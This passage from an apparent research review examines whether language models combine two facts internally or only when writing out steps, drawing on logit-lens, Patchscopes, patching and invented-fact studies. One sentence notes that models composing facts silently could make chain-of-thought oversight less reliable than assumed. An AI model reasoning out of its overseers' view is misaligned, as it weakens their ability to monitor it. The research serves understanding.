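| chain of thought, no search | 50.0 | 44.0 | 28.6 | 60.0 |
| direct answer, one search | 53.3 | 43.6 | 26.5 | 43.2 |
| chain of thought, one search | 65.5 | 55.4 | 38.1 | 57.6 |
| self-ask, up to five searches | 64.8 | 55.9 | 42.9 | 54.8 |

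Writing out the steps helped on every set, with or without a search. MuSiQue was the only set where self-ask clearly beat chain of thought with one search, and its lead there may have come from the extra searches rather than from its format.

In *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG*, Zarrinkia, Srinivasan and Thomo (2026) gave two Llama models about 10,000 tokens of retrieved text with each question. The table shows the percentage answered correctly out of 500 questions from each set.

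| Questions | Parameters | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Self-ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 8 billion | 67.0 | 75.6 | 57.0 |
| HotpotQA | 70 billion | 78.0 | 79.8 | 70.0 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 8 billion | 31.4 | 52.6 | 42.2 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 70 billion | 48.8 | 56.4 | 58.6 |
| MuSiQue | 8 billion | 23.6 | 37.0 | 25.0 |
| MuSiQue | 70 billion | 35.2 | 38.2 | 46.8 |

Self-ask beat chain of thought only with the larger model, and on HotpotQA it did worse than direct answering. The chain-of-thought prompt also told the model to break the question down, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of sub-questions. The self-ask prompt reused solved examples that Press and colleagues had written for a different setting, so the examples may have suited this task badly.

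Some of the benefit of chain of thought came from answering more questions. On MuSiQue, the smaller model declined to answer 52.0% of the questions when answering directly but only 29.2% with chain of thought. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer was nearly the same, at about 49% when answering directly and 52% with chain of thought. Writing out its reasoning may have helped it answer questions it would otherwise not have attempted, but the higher score alone does not show that it became better at combining facts.

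### Why writing the bridge entity helps

Within a forward pass, a model cannot return to an earlier layer. Balesni and colleagues describe a model that stores the performer of "Imagine" in layer 20 and John Lennon's spouse in layer 10. By the time the model has found Lennon, it has already passed the layer that stores his spouse. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, two facts would be in the right order about half the time, or more often if the model stored some facts in several layers.

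Once the model writes "John Lennon", the next pass processes the name as input from the first layer up, including layer 10, so it no longer matters which of the two facts is stored in an earlier layer.

Writing out the bridge entity also changes its form. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) argues that further training on a new fact teaches a model to output the bridge, whereas the second look-up needs the bridge in the form it has when the model reads its name. The hidden state that leads the model to write "Lennon" may differ from the one that forms when the model reads "Lennon". Writing the name avoids this problem because the model then reads it like any other text.

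Shi also tested how early the bridge has to arrive. The prompts asked for a fact about something described indirectly, such as "the country of citizenship of" a certain person. Without changing the prompt's text, Shi replaced the hidden state at the last token of this description with one taken from the same model while it processed a sentence such as "This is about Japan".

Replacing the hidden state in the early to middle layers (2 to 10 in one model, 6 to 12 in another) raised accuracy from 3–6% to 20–26%. Naming the country in the question raised it to 22–34%, so the replacement provided 60 to 90% of that benefit. Replacing the hidden state in late layers failed. The bridge can therefore enter after the first layer, but it has to arrive early enough for the model to use it. The test leaves some uncertainty, because the models failed most of these questions even when the prompt named the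 country.

Writing out the steps also rarely does harm. On SOCRATES, Yang and colleagues found almost no cases in which a model composed the facts when answering directly but failed with chain of thought.

### When the two facts are in different languages

Chain of thought was less effective in a January 2026 study by Meng, Mohammed and Monz, *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, which gave models two documents for each two-hop question, sometimes in different languages. In one example, models had to name the government position held by the actress who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. An English document says that Shirley Temple played Archer, and a French one says that Temple later served as US chief of protocol.

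The researchers first removed every question that the models could answer without all the necessary documents, so a model could not rely on its memory or on a single document. They then translated the remaining English questions and documents into French, Russian, Arabic and Chinese.

Google's Gemma 3 27B answered both sub-questions correctly for up to 18% of the two-hop questions it got wrong. This percentage is a share of the wrong answers, whereas the compositionality gap is a share of the questions for which the model answered both sub-questions correctly. Suppose a model gets 500 two-hop questions wrong but answers both sub-questions correctly for 90 of them (18%). If it answers both correctly for 450 questions in total, its gap is 20%, but if it does so for only 300, its gap is 30%.

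| Language of the question | All text in the same language | At least one document in another language |
|---|---|---|
| English | 14% | 11% |
| French | 16% | 10% |
| Russian | 3% | 5% |
| Arabic | 17% | 10% |
| Chinese | 18% | 8% |

The highest share came from questions with all the text in Chinese, so mixing languages did not cause it. Mixing languages tended to lower overall scores, though, mainly when the document with the final answer was in a different language from the question. A lower share in the right-hand column can mean the model made more errors of other kinds, such as getting a sub-question wrong.

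The opposite failure was also common. When Chinese questions came with documents in other languages, the model failed only the first sub-question in 33% of the cases where it answered the two-hop question correctly. A correct final answer therefore does not show that the model could have written the correct intermediate answer.

The researchers then tried two kinds of written help on the questions where the model had both sub-answers right but the final answer wrong. Telling the model to think step by step fixed only some of these failures. A three-stage prompt worked much better:

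1. The model answers the first sub-question.
2. The program inserts this answer into the second sub-question, and the model answers that.
3. The model sees both sub-questions with its answers and then answers the original question.

This raised the average F1 score on these questions from 7.16 to 39.77. But the researchers supplied the sub-questions, whereas in self-ask the model writes them itself. They therefore present the result as an upper limit on what better decomposition could achieve, not as a practical method.

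A score of about 40 is also surprisingly low. The answer to the second sub-question is normally the answer to the whole question, so in the third stage the model usually only has to repeat it. Wording probably explains part of the shortfall, since a correct answer phrased differently from the reference answer gets a low F1 score.

### Written steps also help with single facts

Writing also helps models answer questions that need only one fact, so the whole improvement from writing can't be treated as a measure of composition. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues at Google Research and the Technion found this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), which tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig.

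They distinguished between storing a fact and being able to recall it. To test storage, they gave the model the passage that leads up to the fact and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question about it. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage. For example, two asked where Oasis first played, and two asked which band first played there. A model had to answer each question correctly in more than half of its attempts.

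The strongest models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95 to 98% of the facts. Without written reasoning, they failed to recall 26 to 34% of the facts, but with it they failed on only 11 to 12%. Reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of those it had apparently not stored. Each question needs only one fact, so composition is unlikely to explain the improvement.

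This standard for recall is stricter than the one in most two-hop tests, which ask about each fact in only one direction. On questions in the original direction, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts without reasoning, compared with 74% on reversed questions. Even so, a model that can write before answering a two-hop question may recall a fact it would otherwise miss.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why writing helps with recall. They replaced the written reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with this filler on one set of mostly single-hop questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another set. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the model evidently benefits from the extra computation even when the text contains no useful information.

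Related facts also help a model recall an answer. When the model answered directly, it gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. It gave the right name when the prompt listed facts about the other kings from its earlier reasoning, but not when the prompt contained filler of similar length. A chain of thought about Aguilera could therefore help a model recall her birth year before it combines any facts.

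### How to separate recall from composition

Gekhman and colleagues found no evidence that reasoning helped more with complex questions than with simple ones. But they had few complex questions, and these covered different facts from the simple ones. They note that a proper test would need a simple and a complex version of the same question. Two-hop question sets already contain such pairs. For example, "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in 1980?" is the second half of the Aguilera question.

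A fair comparison would let the model write before answering the sub-questions as well as the two-hop question. If we leave aside correct answers that come from shortcuts,

two-hop accuracy = share of pairs known × share of known pairs composed

Suppose a model knows 60% of the pairs in direct answering and composes 60% of those. With writing, it knows 75% and composes 96%.

| What writing improves | Pairs known | Known pairs composed | Two-hop accuracy |
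|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (direct answering) | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| recall only | 75% | 60% | 45% |
| composition only | 60% | 96% | 57.6% |
| both | 75% | 96% | 72% |

Accuracy rises from 36% to 72%. Of the 36-point gain, better recall alone would add 9 points and better composition alone would add 21.6, while the other 5.4 require both improvements. A tester who lets the model write only before answering the two-hop question would see the full gain but could not tell how much came from recall and how much from composition.

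By this reasoning, the Bamboogle and HotpotQA scores above do not show how much writing improved composition, because they include questions whose facts the model could not recall directly. SOCRATES gives better evidence because it counts only questions for which the model answered both sub-questions directly. Models do much better on it with written reasoning, and that gain can't come from recalling facts they couldn't recall directly.

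A model may still recall a fact less reliably inside a two-hop question than when asked for it alone. To check, a tester could ask the Aguilera question after each of three texts of equal length: meaningless filler, true facts about her that leave out her birth year, and a passage that includes the year. If accuracy rises only with the third text, the model needed the birth year, which is the bridge entity. If the first two help nearly as much, extra computation or related facts explain most of the benefit.

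## Whether models find the intermediate answer internally

When a model answers a two-hop question directly, the bridge entity never appears in the text. To find out whether the model found it, researchers have to examine the hidden states, either by converting them into words or by changing them and seeing whether the answer changes.

### How to read and change hidden states

The simplest tool is the logit lens. A model normally converts only the hidden state from its last layer into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to a hidden state from an earlier layer:

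probabilities = softmax(W × normalized hidden state)

The matrix W gives every token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose a model is processing "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". If "John" becomes one of the most likely tokens in layer 15, the hidden state there probably contains information about John Lennon.

The logit lens shows single tokens, so "John" could refer to a different John. It also assumes that earlier layers store information in the same form as the last one. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens gives no plausible predictions for some models, such as BLOOM and GPT Neo, and that its results are hard to interpret even when it seems to work. A model can therefore represent the bridge entity even when the lens doesn't show it.

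Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, use a model's own ability to write text to describe a hidden state. Tests for a bridge entity follow four steps:

1. Run the model on the two-hop question and save the hidden state of one token at one layer.
2. Give the model an unrelated prompt that lists a few names, each with a short description, and ends with the placeholder "x".
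3. At a chosen layer, replace the placeholder's hidden state with the saved one.
4. Let the model continue writing, and check whether it names the bridge entity.

The method works better than the logit lens in early layers. For example, Ghandeharioun and colleagues followed a model as it processed the last word of "Alexander the Great". Hidden states from successive layers produced text about Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander.

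The unrelated prompt does not mention "Imagine", so if the model writes "John Lennon", the saved hidden state must have caused that output. But the model keeps processing the hidden state after the swap, and the remaining layers might turn a representation of only "the performer of Imagine" into "John Lennon". The bridge would then seem to appear earlier than it did. The method can also miss a bridge that is represented too weakly for the model to name without its original context. Yang and colleagues therefore treat the results from this method as a lower bound on how often the model represents the bridge.

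Neither tool shows that the model uses the bridge. To test this, researchers use activation patching, in which they replace a hidden state while the model runs and check whether the answer changes. If they swap in a hidden state that represents Bruce Springsteen and the answer changes from Yoko Ono to Springsteen's wife, Patti Scialfa, the model must be using the performer to find the spouse. If it changes to some other wrong answer, the swap may just have disrupted the model.

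| Tool | What a positive result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| logit lens | the hidden state favors the first token of the bridge's name | whether the model uses the bridge |
| Patchscopes | the model can get from the hidden state to the bridge's name | whether the bridge was already there, and whether the model uses it |
| swapping hidden states | the swapped part affects the answer | whether the effect comes from the bridge or from disruption |

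### Stronger evidence for the first hop than for the second

In February 2024, Yang and colleagues released the first large study of this question. They gave 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types to LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and tested the two hops separately.

For the first hop, they used the logit lens at the end of the phrase that describes the bridge. Their recall score is the log probability of the first token of the bridge's name. They compared the score for "Stevie Wonder" in "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" with its score when "Thriller", a Michael Jackson song, replaced "Superstition". In a second comparison, they kept the song but changed "the singer" to "a plagiarist". If the model identifies the singer, the score should be higher for the original prompt. By chance, it would be higher half the time.

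For the second hop, they compared the model's predictions for the two-hop prompt with its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". With p₂ and p₁ as the two sets of probabilities, their consistency score is

consistency = −½H(p₂, p₁) − ½H(p₁, p₂)

where H is the cross-entropy, which grows as the predictions diverge. They then calculated what would happen if they nudged the hidden state h in the direction that raises the recall score fastest:

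h′ = h + α × (gradient of the recall score)

If consistency starts to rise as α increases from zero, strengthening the model's internal representation of Stevie Wonder brings its answer closer to the one it gives when the prompt names him. Chance is again 50%. The table shows the result at the best layer for each test.

| Test | 7 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| recall is higher with the right song | 71% | 72% | 78% |
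| recall is higher with the right relation | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| consistency rises with recall | 64% | 65% | 61% |

Only the first hop improved with model size. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may be why the compositionality gap did not shrink in larger GPT-3 models. This is plausible, but their evidence comes from a different model family.

The smallest model passed both the first-hop test with the right song and the second-hop test on up to 46% of prompts, compared with 25% by chance. But a model that passed two independent tests 71% and 64% of the time would pass both about 45% of the time. The combined figure is therefore weak evidence that the two hops work together.

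These percentages also don't show how often a model found the bridge. The first test counts any increase in probability, so a rise from one in a million to two in a million counts as much as a rise from 1% to 50%. But the researchers changed one layer at a time and looked for one particular path, so they may also have missed composition that takes place elsewhere.

Results varied widely across the 52 types of question, so an average over all of them obscures strong results on some. For prompts about the president of the country with a given national anthem, for example, the largest model passed the first-hop test up to 100% of the time and the second-hop test up to 82%.

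### When the bridge arrives too late

Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes to find out when each step happens in six models. In the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", they examined the models at the end of "Imagine", where the model has read the full description of the bridge, and at the last word, "is", where it has to produce the answer.

When the models answered correctly, they typically worked in three stages. "John Lennon" appeared at "Imagine" in the early layers, information moved from there to "is" in the middle layers, and then "Yoko Ono" appeared at "is". The researchers detected the movement by blocking attention between the two words in seven layers at a time and checking whether the output changed. They also looked for the bridge at "is" with the logit lens and Patchscopes.

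The table gives the average layer at which each stage first appeared in Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers. In the wrong cases, the model answered both single-hop questions correctly but got the two-hop question wrong.

| Stage | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| bridge appears at the end of its description | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| information moves to the last word | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| correct answer appears at the last word | 13.5 | 17.2 |

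The bridge usually appeared before the information moved when the model answered correctly, but after it moved when the model failed. In the failures, the bridge also appeared about three layers later, which left fewer layers for the second look-up.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker in the other models. The bridge appeared later in wrong cases for three of them, by 0.2 to 2.1 layers on average, but slightly earlier for LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B. The test for movement was also looser for wrong answers, because any change in the text after blocking attention counted, whereas a correct answer had to become wrong. This could make the movement seem earlier in wrong cases than it was.

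Biran and colleagues then tested whether more layers would help. They took a hidden state from a later layer, inserted it at the same word in an earlier layer, and let the model continue. This method, which they call back-patching, lets the model use its early layers again without supplying the bridge or the answer. It corrected 32 to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the word.

In back-patching, a failure counts as corrected if any combination of layers produces the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 ways to move a hidden state from a later layer to an earlier one, so some of the corrections may be luck. To estimate how many, a tester could count how often the same search produces one particular wrong answer, such as the name of another performer's spouse. The researchers say that back-patching is impractical for answering questions because nobody knows in advance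 which layers to choose. Still, the corrections suggest that many failures occur even though the model contains everything it needs to answer correctly.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues also used patching to correct failed composition. On a set of two-step factual questions, patching raised accuracy from 19.6% to 50%, while chain of thought reached 35.7%.

### Several candidate countries at once

Shalev and colleagues found a process less clear-cut than a model either finding or missing a single bridge entity. They tested four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on 6,547 birthplace questions from Compositional Celebrities. At each layer, they used the scores behind the logit lens to measure how strongly the hidden state favored each of the 117 countries in the set.

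In the middle layers, several countries became prominent at once. In later layers, they faded and possible answers grew stronger, ranked in roughly the same order. For example, if France was strongest, followed by Belgium and Canada, then Paris tended to be the strongest answer, followed by Brussels and Ottawa. The researchers conclude that the models process several candidate bridges in parallel.

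To test the connection, they tried to predict the final scores of the possible answers from the scores of the countries:

answer scores ≈ Q × country scores

Q is a table of numbers that depends on the second hop, such as "capital" or "calling code", but not on the celebrity. The researchers fitted Q on some of the questions and tested it on the rest. From about two-thirds of the way through the layers, the country scores explained more than half of the variation in the answer scores on average. For the first digit of calling codes in LLaMA 2 13B, they explained 86%. On average, the country scores in the middle layers predicted the final answers better than the answer scores in those layers did.

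The researchers also asked the models about 100 invented people, who have no birthplace to remember. The models still favored certain countries, and the tables fitted on real celebrities explained more than 30% of the variation in the answers. So the link between countries and answers does not depend on memorized facts about each person.

The correlation between the two scores may still not result from composition. A French-sounding name could suggest both "France" and "Paris", raising both scores even if the model never used one to find the other. Shalev and colleagues did not change any hidden states to rule this out, and they acknowledge that their analysis does not show direct causality.

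If the models do work this way, some composition failures may occur because a wrong intermediate answer slightly outweighs the right one. For example, a model that correctly names France when asked for the country directly might slightly favor Belgium in the two-hop question and answer "Brussels". It would have carried out both steps, but with the wrong country.

### Countries and years inside the model

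Shalev and colleagues needed intermediate answers with clear single tokens, which years lack. Yang and colleagues could still compare countries and years as intermediate answers on SOCRATES, and they found that models compose far more often through countries.

In one study, researchers used Patchscopes on Mistral 7B, including only questions for which the model knew both facts. They took the hidden state at the end of a phrase such as "the year Scarlett Johansson was born", inserted it into an unrelated prompt, and checked whether the model would write "1984". The usual prompt begins with a description of Syria, which they replaced with one of the video game StarCraft to avoid steering the model toward countries. They made three attempts for each combination of layers and counted a success if any of them named the intermediate answer.

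Country bridges appeared more often than year bridges. This suggests that questions with a year as the bridge start to go wrong at the first hop, where the model often fails to form a clear representation of the year even though it can give the year when asked.

Part of the difference may come from the method. The example prompt describes a game, an actor and a company, so a model may continue it more naturally with a country than with a year. A country is also easier to guess correctly, because a few countries account for many universities and celebrities. Applying the same method to prompts that state the country or the year outright would test this. If the year were still harder to recover, the method would explain at least some of the result.

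### Answers without a visible bridge

In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick found that whether the intermediate answer appears inside the model depends strongly on the task. They used the logit lens to rank the possible next tokens at each layer of Llama 3 3B. The intermediate answer scored 1 if it ranked first, ½ if it ranked second, and so on, and they recorded its best score across all layers. They included only cases in which the model got both steps and the whole question right, and only the 12 tasks with enough such cases.

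In 82% of cases, the score was either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, so there was usually either a clear sign of the intermediate result, which the researchers call the compositional mode, or almost none, which they call the direct mode. The English opposite of a word nearly always appeared before the model gave the Spanish word for it, but a film director's name almost never appeared before the model gave the director's birth year.

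They then looked for a reason in the model's embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer, and the corresponding vectors that it uses to score possible outputs. In some tasks, adding the same vector t to every input brings it close to the right answer:

answer vector ≈ input vector + t

The researchers estimated t from 100 examples of each task and measured how well it worked on the rest. The better t worked on a task, the less often the intermediate result appeared. The correlation across tasks was strong, with an r² of 0.65, and the average r² over the five models tested was 0.66. This may be because a model uses the direct route when training has arranged its vectors to make that route easy, and composes otherwise.

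Twelve tasks is a small sample for this conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for an r² of 0.65 runs from about 0.2 to 0.9, and testing other models on the same kinds of tasks does not remove this uncertainty. When the researchers replaced the logit lens with a version of Patchscopes, r² dropped to 0.30. They suggest that the logit lens may be better at detecting intermediate results in these tasks.

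Their measure of fit may also be weak because it uses cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors. If the vectors for different years point in similar directions, adding t could bring every film's vector close to those for years in general without distinguishing 1942 from 1971. A good fit would then show that the answers belong to a narrow category, not that the model has a direct rule for finding them.

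Across tasks, accuracy was only weakly related to the presence of the intermediate result (r² = 0.22), and with so few tasks the true value could be zero. Models can apparently reach correct answers with or without the intermediate result.

Khandelwal and Pavlick also tested whether the intermediate results affected the answers. They took the hidden state in which an intermediate result was clearest while the model found the German opposite of one word. They then inserted it while the model found the Spanish opposite of another word. The original Spanish answer's score fell by 0.95, while the score of the Spanish opposite of the first word rose by only 0.20. Even so, the rise is good evidence that the model used the intermediate result, because random disruption would be unlikely to favor that particular word.

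### Whether the hops follow the order of the layers

Studies by Biran and colleagues and others suggested that a model finds the bridge in earlier layers and the answer in later ones. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this order holds for longer chains. They gave GPT-J and Llama 3 8B questions with two to four hops from the MQuAKE dataset, and examined cases in which the model answered the whole question and every single-hop question correctly.

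They used Patchscopes to find the first bridge at the end of the head entity's name and the final answer at the last token of the question. The table gives the average earliest layer for each.

| Model and chain length | First bridge | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, two hops | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| GPT-J, three hops | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| GPT-J, four hops | 5.4 | 9.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, two hops | 4.6 | 10.1 |
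| Llama 3 8B, three hops | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, four hops | 5.6 | 4.2 |

In two-hop questions, the bridge appeared before the answer, as expected. In three-hop questions, both models' answers appeared before the second bridge, though only slightly before it in GPT-J. In four-hop questions, Llama 3's final answer appeared before even the first bridge. A model that needed each bridge to find the next entity could not reach the final answer before any of the bridges.

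Liu and colleagues propose that the early layers activate many related entities at once, including possible answers, and that attention in later layers selects among them. For instance, a question that asks for a continent could make "Europe" likely before the model has identified the person or country involved. This resembles the parallel candidates that Shalev and colleagues found, except that the answer candidates can appear before the bridge entities.

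An answer that appears early may still have little influence. To test this, the researchers added random noise to the head entity, saved the damaged hidden states, and inserted them one at a time into a normal run. In GPT-J, damage to the last few tokens in early layers lowered the probability of the correct answer more than damage to the head entity, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3 8B, damage at the head entity mattered much more. GPT-J, the weaker model, seems to rely more on early associations between the question and the answer.

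The timing is also less certain than it looks in the table. Patchscopes produces noisy text from early layers, and a common answer such as "Europe" may appear there by chance. The reversal in Llama 3's four-hop questions remained after the researchers filtered out suspicious outputs. But the model may have done some of the work after the swap, which could affect the result for the answer more than the result for the bridge. The results are good evidence against a strict rule that models resolve one hop after another, but they don't contradict the order that Biran and colleagues found for two-hop questions.

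### Turning a correct answer into the bridge

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Ömer Tekin Yavuz studied three small models that often gave the bridge as their answer when they failed a two-hop question. Yavuz asked whether changing a few neurons, each a single number inside an MLP layer, could cause this error in questions the models normally answered correctly.

One question was who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The bridge is Simba and the answer is Scar. Yavuz first asked the model who the main character is, then copied the values of 12 selected neurons from that run into the run on the two-hop question, at the last token only. The model now answered "Simba". Across the three models, the answer began with the bridge in 26 of 32 cases. Copying 12 randomly chosen neurons never had this effect.

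These results show that a few neurons can determine whether a model gives the bridge or the final answer. But the copied values came from a question whose answer was Simba, so the results do not show that the model normally finds Simba as a step toward answering Scar.

Disruption also accounts for part of the effect. Yavuz measured how much each change reduced the correct answer's lead over the bridge. Copying values from the matching simple question typically removed 152 to 189% of the lead, enough to put the bridge ahead. Copying values from an unrelated two-hop question still removed 85 to 92%, about half as much.

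A separate experiment shows why this control matters. Yavuz found 12 neurons in another small model that seemed important for questions about capitals. Setting them to zero reduced the correct answer's lead by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing their values with those from other capital questions also changed almost nothing. The neurons contributed to the answer, but there was no sign that they held information about a particular country.

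The selected neurons were not unique either. For the Lion King question, four of the 12 were enough to change the Qwen model's answer. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group put the bridge ahead, two subsets with no neurons in common could each do this alone. Finding neurons that change an answer therefore does not show that the model combines the facts only there.

### What a visible or missing bridge means

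If finding the bridge were enough for composition, models would find it much more often before correct answers than before wrong ones. The table shows how often Biran and colleagues could recover the bridge at the end of the phrase that describes it. The models knew both facts in the cases they got wrong.

| Model | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 56% | 41% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 49% | 48% |
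| Llama 3 8B | 46% | 46% |
| Llama 3 70B | 63% | 57% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 75% | 78% |
| Pythia 12B | 73% | 61% |

The differences are small for most models, and in Pythia 6.9B the bridge appeared slightly more often before wrong answers. Khandelwal and Pavlick also found clear intermediate results for many wrong answers when they examined each task separately. Detecting the bridge inside a model therefore does not show that the model used it. The model may have retrieved "John Lennon" too late, failed to carry that result to the last token, or answered through a direct association with "Imagine".

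The compositionality gap combines different kinds of failure. In nearly half of Llama 3 8B's failures, the first hop had produced a recognizable intermediate answer, so improving the first hop alone would probably not fix them. In the rest, the intermediate answer may have been missing, or its signal may have been too weak for the method to detect.

A missing bridge is equally ambiguous. Patchscopes found no bridge in 54% of Llama 3 8B's correct cases. The model may have memorized those answers, but Patchscopes may also have missed the bridge, or the model may have used a general rule that leads from the head entity to the answer without it. Unlike memorization, such a rule would also work for pairs the model had never seen together. Distinguishing the two requires knowing which pairs appeared together in training, which cannot be determined from hidden states.

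## Tests with invented facts

A researcher who makes up facts and teaches them to a model knows which ones appeared together in training. Suppose a model learns from one text that Russ is married to Hay, and from another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The couple is invented, so the model cannot have seen Russ linked to Showing. If it names the birthplace of Russ's spouse without writing anything else first, it has either combined the two facts or guessed correctly. Researchers can estimate how often a guess would be correct from the number of possible answers.

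With invented facts, researchers also don't need to search through billions of documents, as Yang and colleagues did for SOCRATES. But a model may store an invented fact from a few dozen training sentences differently from a fact that appeared thousands of times in its training data.

### Two facts taught in separate texts

Balesni and colleagues invented 693 triplets, each with a person, the person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on these facts. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of texts. The table shows which questions they used for training and which for testing.

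| Triplets | Sub-questions | Two-hop question, answered in steps | Two-hop question, answered directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 demonstrated | training | training | training |
| 243 held out | training | test | test |

The demonstrated triplets showed the models how to answer a two-hop question, and the held-out triplets tested whether the models could do the same with other facts. Each question appeared in 30 phrasings, so there were (450 × 4 + 243 × 2) × 30 = 68,580 training examples.

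All four models learned the single facts, and they did well on the held-out two-hop questions when they wrote out the steps. When they answered directly, they did no better than chance, so their compositionality gap was close to 100%.

Accuracy could miss partial progress, such as a model ranking the right city second. The researchers therefore also measured the loss, which falls as a model gives the correct answer a higher probability. They could do this for Llama and Qwen. In both, the loss for the right city was nearly the same as for a random city from the other test answers, so neither model had begun to favor the right one.

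The researchers then tried two ways of making Llama compose. One was to make the model store the second fact of each pair in later layers than the first, so that it could use them in that order. They trained only the lower layers (0 to 12) on the first facts and only the middle layers (12 to 24) on the second facts, then trained the whole model on two-hop questions. The loss fell slightly but stayed close to chance.

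Their other method rewarded the model during training for representing the bridge entity in layer 10, at the end of the words that describe it. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not reliably for the test questions, and its direct answers did not improve. The experiment therefore cannot show whether representing the bridge entity would have been enough to improve them.

### Where composition does work

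Direct answers improved when both facts about a couple appeared in the same training document. But Balesni and colleagues point out that the model could also use such a document to link Russ directly to Showing.

They made this harder by placing facts about other couples between the two. Accuracy fell with three other couples and dropped to chance with ten, although the loss stayed slightly better than chance. Even these results may not come from composition. With three other couples, the document names four cities, so a model that had learned only which cities appeared alongside Russ could pick the right one a quarter of the time.

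Llama could also combine facts absent from its training data when the prompt stated them along with ten other couples and their cities. The researchers report accuracy above zero. A stricter baseline would be 9%, the accuracy expected from picking one of the 11 cities in the prompt at random.

The most convincing success came from joining an invented fact to a real one. The researchers taught Llama, for instance, that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala. They then asked who created her favorite language, which requires knowing that Martin Odersky created Scala. They built 17 sets of about 20 invented facts and asked 63 types of question.

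Llama recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so it knew both facts for about 65% of the two-hop questions. Its direct answers were correct for about 20% of all the questions. If it knew both facts whenever it answered correctly, it composed about 31% of the pairs it knew (20/65), so the compositionality gap was roughly 69%.

Balesni and colleagues consider shortcuts impossible here, but a few questions about countries may contain a clue. One of their examples gives Finland as Hassan-Virtanen's country of birth, and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname. But surnames don't indicate a person's favorite programming language, so they can't explain successes on those questions.

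The researchers warn against two opposite mistakes. When a model answers two-hop questions about real people, readers may conclude that it combined the facts, when it had memorized the answers or seen the facts together in training. Someone who sees only that models fail when both facts are invented may conclude that language models cannot combine facts at all without writing out the steps, although the same Llama model did so when one of the facts was real. The second mistake could make people too confident that they can oversee an AI system by reading its chain of thought.

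Balesni and colleagues could not explain why a real second fact made such a difference. They ruled out the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the use of paraphrases as causes. Experiments with small models suggest an explanation.

### Delayed generalization in small models

Researchers who train a model from scratch control every fact it sees. In 2024, Wang and colleagues invented the facts for the models that could compare two people's ages but not chain facts. They gave each of 2,000 entities 20 random facts, for a total of 40,000. The models learned all of these facts, but their two-hop training examples used only 95% of them. This report calls those "composed facts" and the other 5%, which appeared only on their own, "isolated facts".

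An eight-layer model trained with 7.2 two-hop examples per composed fact had fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. At that point it correctly answered at most 9.2% of new two-hop questions about composed facts. The researchers kept training, and after about 50 times as many steps its accuracy on these questions was almost perfect. Researchers call such a jump in accuracy, long after a model has fitted its training data, grokking.

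Wang and colleagues explain the delay by how much the model has to store. A model that memorizes everything must store the 40,000 single facts plus 273,600 two-hop answers. A model that composes stores the single facts in its lower layers and, in its upper layers, a second copy of those it uses as second hops, for a total of at most 80,000. Memorizing comes first because it is easier to learn, but training also includes a penalty on large weights, which slowly favors the smaller solution. Two other results support this account. A stronger penalty sped up the change, and so did more two-hop examples per fact, which give a memorizing model more to store. More data at the same ratio made no difference. With 18 examples per fact, the model reached 96.7% on new questions before it had finished fitting the training data.

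Accuracy on questions that joined two isolated facts stayed at 0% even after two million training steps, and larger models did no better. By the same account, nothing in training encouraged the model to store a second copy of these facts in its upper layers.

The 243 held-out triplets of Balesni and colleagues also consist of isolated facts, since neither fact in a triplet appeared in a two-hop example. Their result is therefore what we would expect from Wang and colleagues' work, even for a model as large as GPT-4o. The training data also did little to encourage composition, since the ratio of two-hop facts to single facts in the demonstrated triplets was only 0.5.

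### Why the second fact matters more

An isolated fact can be the first hop or the second. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, tested the two cases separately. Their models learned in three stages. They first memorized, then answered new questions that join two composed facts, and much later answered questions that start with an isolated fact and end with a composed one. The models never learned to answer questions with an isolated fact as the second hop.

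To check this, the researchers removed some facts from the second hop in every training example but left them in the first. The model then failed on test questions that used those facts as the second hop, while its other answers were unaffected. The model also learned to use facts sooner when they appeared more often as second hops.

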